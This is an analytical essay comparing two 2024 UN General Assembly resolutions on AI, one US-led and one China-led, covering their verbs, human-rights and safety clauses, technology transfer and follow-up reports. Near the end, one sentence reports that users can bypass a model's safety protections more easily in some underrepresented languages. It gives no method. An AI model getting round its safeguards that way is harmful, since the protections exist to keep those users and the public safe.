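In both resolutions, the Assembly uses a few verbs to address governments, and its choice of verb shows how strongly it is pressing them. None of these verbs creates a legal duty, since resolutions of this kind only recommend. "Resolves" is closest to a promise, because the members are stating what they intend to do. "Urges" and "calls upon" are firm requests, while "encourages" is a softer one that is easier not to act on. The Assembly "invites" companies, universities and others over whom it has no authority, and it "requests" things of the Secretary-General, who works for the members. When it "recognizes" or "acknowledges" something, it is not asking anyone to act.

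No official scale ranks these verbs, but diplomats negotiate over them, and news reports tend to blur the differences between them. *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024), from the legal news service JURIST, says the Assembly called upon states both to lift obstacles for developing countries and to put capacity-building into their national plans. Resolution 78/311 does call upon states to lift obstacles (paragraph 4), but it only encourages them to put capacity-building into their national plans (paragraph 2).

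### Resolution 78/265: aid, human rights and safety

The American text has 13 operative paragraphs. In the first two, the UN General Assembly resolves to bridge digital divides and to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The preamble defines such systems as human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical and inclusive, among other qualities. It includes no test for any of these, and few if any large language models would qualify if "explainable" were read strictly. In paragraph 3, the Assembly encourages governments to develop rules for AI together with companies, researchers and civil society.

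In paragraph 4, the Assembly calls upon governments to help developing countries and lists seven ways to do so, including better connectivity, more money for research, and help in using data and "compute resources", the processing power that AI needs. One of the seven is "urgently mobilizing" technology transfer, training, technical assistance and finance. The paragraph gives no amounts or deadlines, and it does not single out any group of countries to pay.

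The strongest request in either resolution is in paragraph 5, where the Assembly calls upon all governments to "refrain from or cease" using any AI system that nobody could run without breaking international human rights law, or that creates "undue risks" for people's rights. IISD, a sustainable development think tank, quoted this passage at length in its summary.

Very few systems are impossible to use lawfully. Face recognition can help police find a missing child as well as follow a dissident. "Undue risks" covers far more, but the Assembly did not define the term or appoint anyone to apply it, so each government judges its own systems. The paragraph also covers only use, so a government remains free to build or export a system that it should not run at home. The European Union's AI Act is more specific and bans particular uses such as social scoring and predictive policing, as *The UN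 General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* points out. Still, the resolution excludes only military AI, so it covers police surveillance.

The safety measures are in paragraph 6, a 17-item list introduced with the weaker verb "encourages". Governments should promote testing for risks during development and before deployment. After release, users and outsiders should be able to report vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents. Watermarks or labels should help people recognise AI-generated content, "where technically feasible and appropriate". People affected by automated decisions should get notice and an explanation, with human review or, where appropriate, another way to challenge the result. Other items cover biased data, copyright, job losses and security.

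The drafting is untidy in places. In one item the Assembly encourages governments to promote good AI by "calling upon Member States" to close the gender gap in digital access, which means governments would be calling upon themselves. Someone probably copied the line from another resolution.

The list's opening sentence limits the request to what is appropriate and in line with national priorities, and it accepts that countries have "distinct national regulatory and governance approaches". This leaves room for very different laws. The American Journal of International Law note mentions Chinese rules from 2023 that forbid generative AI from producing content that damages the national image. A Chinese official could cite those rules as the kind of domestic regulation that paragraph 6 encourages. A critic could reply that the same paragraph mentions obligations under international law, but nobody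 is responsible for settling the dispute.

Biden's executive order of October 2023 was more demanding than the resolution his diplomats put to the world. According to the note, the order required developers of powerful systems to share safety test results with the government. Paragraph 6 of the resolution does not specify who should test systems, what standard to use, or what should happen when a system fails. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the resolution still stands.

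In paragraph 7 of the American text, the Assembly "urges" governments to share good practice on managing data and to work towards compatible approaches to "trusted cross-border data flows". It uses that verb nowhere else in the text. American technology companies depend on moving data between countries, so the request served a commercial interest as well as a principle. China restricts the export of some data, and the text it led in July does not mention cross-border flows.

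In paragraph 9, the Assembly encourages companies to obey the law and follow the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights.

### Resolution 78/311: training, finance and cooperation

The Chinese text is five pages long, compared with eight for the American one. In paragraph 1 of the Chinese text, the General Assembly resolves to bridge the same divides and to increase cooperation on capacity-building. This includes aid from richer to poorer countries, cooperation among developing countries, and "triangular" projects, in which a richer country or an international organisation supports developing countries that are working together.

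In paragraph 2, the Assembly encourages governments to invest in AI and include it in their development plans, and encourages others to give more money and technical help. In paragraph 3, it calls on the "international community" to create good conditions for cooperation, and adds that everyone must respect human rights. In paragraph 4, it calls for better access to infrastructure, knowledge and skills.

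Paragraph 5 contains most of the practical proposals: exchanges between officials, training courses, technical assistance, technology transfer, AI capacity-building centres and voluntary joint research laboratories. The Assembly addresses it "in particular" to developed countries and to developing countries "in a position to do so". China calls itself a developing country but has the money and technology to help others, so some of the request applies to China too.

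Paragraph 7 encourages governments to weigh benefits and risks when they expand the use of open-source AI, and to act against algorithmic bias. It also asks them to protect linguistic diversity in the data used to train language models. The drafters took this last request almost word for word from the American text.

Summaries of the resolution by JURIST and the American Society of International Law (ASIL) mention an appeal to reduce "technology barriers". The phrase probably comes from paragraph 8, which refers to barriers faced by people, including women and girls, people with disabilities, Indigenous Peoples and those living in poverty or in remote areas. Without that context, a reader could take the phrase for a criticism of export controls.

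The American text uses stronger verbs than the Chinese one on finance and technology transfer. The Assembly "calls upon" governments to mobilise both in the American text but only "encourages" them to do so in the Chinese one, even though these are classic demands of developing countries and China's resolution was devoted to those countries' needs. The American text also mentions computing power, which the Chinese text never does, although American controls on advanced chips were one of China's main complaints. China may have settled for softer verbs to win the support of the rich countries whose money it wanted, or it may have wanted to limit what others could ask of China.

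South Centre (2024), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, described Resolution 78/311 as aiming to foster cooperation and make AI "ethical, equitable, and beneficial to all". The resolution does more for cooperation than for ethics, since it has no list of safety measures like the one in the US-led resolution.

Paragraph 12 of the Chinese text, on the UN's central role in development cooperation, does not mention AI. In the last paragraph of the American text, the Assembly goes further and acknowledges that the UN system "uniquely contributes to reaching global consensus" on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. That is hard to reconcile with the American argument in 2026 that the UN should leave AI alone.

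| | Resolution 78/265 (US-led) | Resolution 78/311 (China-led) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI for the Sustainable Development Goals | Help developing countries build AI capacity |
| Human rights | Call to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law or pose undue risks (para 5) | General duty of respect (paras 2 and 3); no call to stop using any system |
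| Safety measures | Testing, incident reporting, labelling, human oversight (para 6) | Weigh the risks of open-source AI; counter bias (para 7) |
| Technology transfer | "Calls upon" states to mobilise it, on mutually agreed terms (para 4) | "Encourages" it, on mutually agreed terms (para 5) |
| UN role | "Uniquely contributes" to consensus on AI (para 13) | Central in development cooperation (para 12); "important" in AI capacity-building (preamble) |
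| Follow-up | UN agencies to report on progress, with no date (para 10) | UN agencies to report, with no date (para 9); Secretary-General to report in 2025–26 (para 15) |
| Military exclusion | Definition covers only "the non-military domain" (preamble) | Text "does not touch" military development or use (preamble) |

### The call for a fair business environment

ASIL correctly lists international cooperation on a fair business environment among the features of the Chinese resolution, but the wording comes from paragraph 9 of the American one, Resolution 78/265. There, the Assembly recognises the need for more collaboration to promote a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". Paragraph 6 of the Chinese resolution, 78/311, repeats those words exactly.

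The March resolution, though, put the phrase in a long passage about competition, small businesses and entrepreneurs, where it reads mainly as a warning against letting a few companies dominate the market. There, the Assembly only recognised a need. The July resolution gave the phrase its own paragraph, in which the Assembly "calls upon" the international community to act on it. Without the lines about small businesses, the phrase is easier to read as a complaint about governments that shut out foreign companies. Fu used it in that sense on 1 July to criticise the proposed American limits on investment in Chinese AI.

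So Fu was criticising the United States with a phrase from its own resolution, though American diplomats may not have written it. Chinese officials had used very similar language for years to defend Huawei and other companies, and China took part in the talks on the American text. It could have proposed the phrase in the winter and reused it in the summer. Either way, the United States had little reason to object in July to words it had put before the Assembly in March, since Fu's reading of them did not commit it to anything.

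### Technology transfer on "mutually agreed terms"

The phrase "mutually agreed terms" occurs four times in the American text and twice in the Chinese one. It usually qualifies technology transfer. The Americans also applied it to spreading knowledge and to sharing information about the risks of AI systems, so a company could decline to share what it knows about a flaw in its model.

The phrase already protects the owner, but Thomas-Greenfield added that transfer must be "voluntary", probably to rule out pressure. A company that hands over its designs because a government requires it for market access has formally agreed to the terms, but under the American reading that agreement would not be enough. The United States had long accused China of making foreign companies do this, and China denied it.

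Developing countries had previously won better language in a Sustainable Development Goals target, which calls for the transfer of environmentally sound technology on "favourable terms, including on concessional and preferential terms, as mutually agreed". Both AI resolutions keep the condition that terms be mutually agreed but omit the call for favourable terms. A health ministry can therefore cite either resolution when it asks for a diagnostic system, but not to argue for a lower price.

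### The report due from the Secretary-General

The Assembly "requests" something only once in the two texts, in paragraph 15 of Resolution 78/311. There it asked the Secretary-General to report, at the session that ran from September 2025 to September 2026, on the "unique challenges" developing countries face in building AI capacity, and to make recommendations. In mid-2025, the Assembly's agenda guide for that session listed the report as due.

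It is unclear whether Guterres ever published the report separately, so there are no findings or recommendations to attribute to it with confidence. He was asked to report "within existing resources, processes and documents", which let him include his answer in a report on another subject.

Two of his reports from July 2025 cover similar topics to the missing report but are separate from it. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sets out ways to pay for AI capacity. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes the report's aim as helping every country reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", a basic level that no country should be without. Members had requested that report in the Global Digital Compact.

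The other, the United Nations' *Science, technology and innovation for sustainable development* (2025), responds to a 2023 resolution. It comes closer to describing the challenges that paragraph 15 refers to. It cites an index of how ready 170 countries are for new technologies, in which the widest gaps are in skills. The least developed countries score less than half as much on skills as developing countries as a whole, and less than a third as much as developed ones. India ranks 76 places higher on the overall index than its income per person would predict, so income does not fully determine readiness.

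The same report describes several ideas from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Countries could share AI infrastructure on the model of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which pools money for equipment that few members could afford alone. They could also make more use of open data and open-source software, and set up regional centres of excellence. Companies could publish information about their AI, as many now do about their environmental record. Sharing infrastructure is the most ambitious idea and the only one that would directly address the shortage of computing power, but it would need large contributions from governments that have so far promised only to cooperate.

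The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a notice dated 20 November 2026, summarises newer evidence from the scientific panel that the Assembly created in 2025. Countries can benefit from AI without building the most advanced models, and systems designed for specific tasks in health and agriculture have already brought documented gains. But access alone is not enough, because many systems perform much worse in underrepresented languages, and in some of these languages users can get round a model's safety protections more easily.

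### Are agreed principles worth having?

DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) quotes Thomas-Greenfield as calling the American text "just the first step", though an important one. Harris went further, calling it "a historic step toward establishing clear international norms". Those norms are hard to call clear, because the text's strongest paragraph depends on the word "undue", which is not defined.

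The American Journal of International Law note accepts that the resolution contains no rules, but credits it with unusually broad support and with linking AI safety to development more fully than earlier texts had. The broad support is the greater achievement. The Council of Europe adopted the first binding international agreement on AI that spring, but it binds only the states that choose to join. China and Russia are unlikely to join a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but both let paragraph 5 of the resolution pass without a vote. The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* found 118 countries outside the main non-UN initiatives. UN texts are one of the few ways these countries can help shape international principles on AI, and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI had already given most of them one such chance.

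A campaigner against a police surveillance system can also quote agreed wording that her own government did not oppose. But she has no court or committee to take it to, and the government can say that the risk is not undue. Russia's draft of November 2026 borrowed the opening words of paragraph 5, which suggests both that the language has lasted and that a government gives up very little by using it.

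Neither text asks governments to report on what they have done. The Assembly could have invited voluntary reports every two or three years without a treaty, and these would have shown which countries test AI systems before using them and which have stopped using a system. Without such reports, it is hard to tell whether any government changed anything because of either resolution.

The complaint about money is stronger, particularly against the Chinese text, because that text is entirely about training and equipment. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that by July 2026 more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN capacity-building network, but recommendations on a Global Fund for AI were still to come. This progress owes more to the Global Digital Compact than to either resolution, and governments had agreed to negotiate the compact before the United States began talks on its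 resolution.

Leaving out military AI made consensus possible, but it also left some of the most dangerous uses uncovered. It creates a practical problem too, because an army and a hospital can run the same general-purpose model, and the safety principles in the American text apply only to the hospital's use. Meanwhile, the United States was collecting support for a separate declaration on military AI, which it had written on its own. By October 2024, 54 countries had backed that declaration, fewer than half as many as had sponsored Resolution 78/265.
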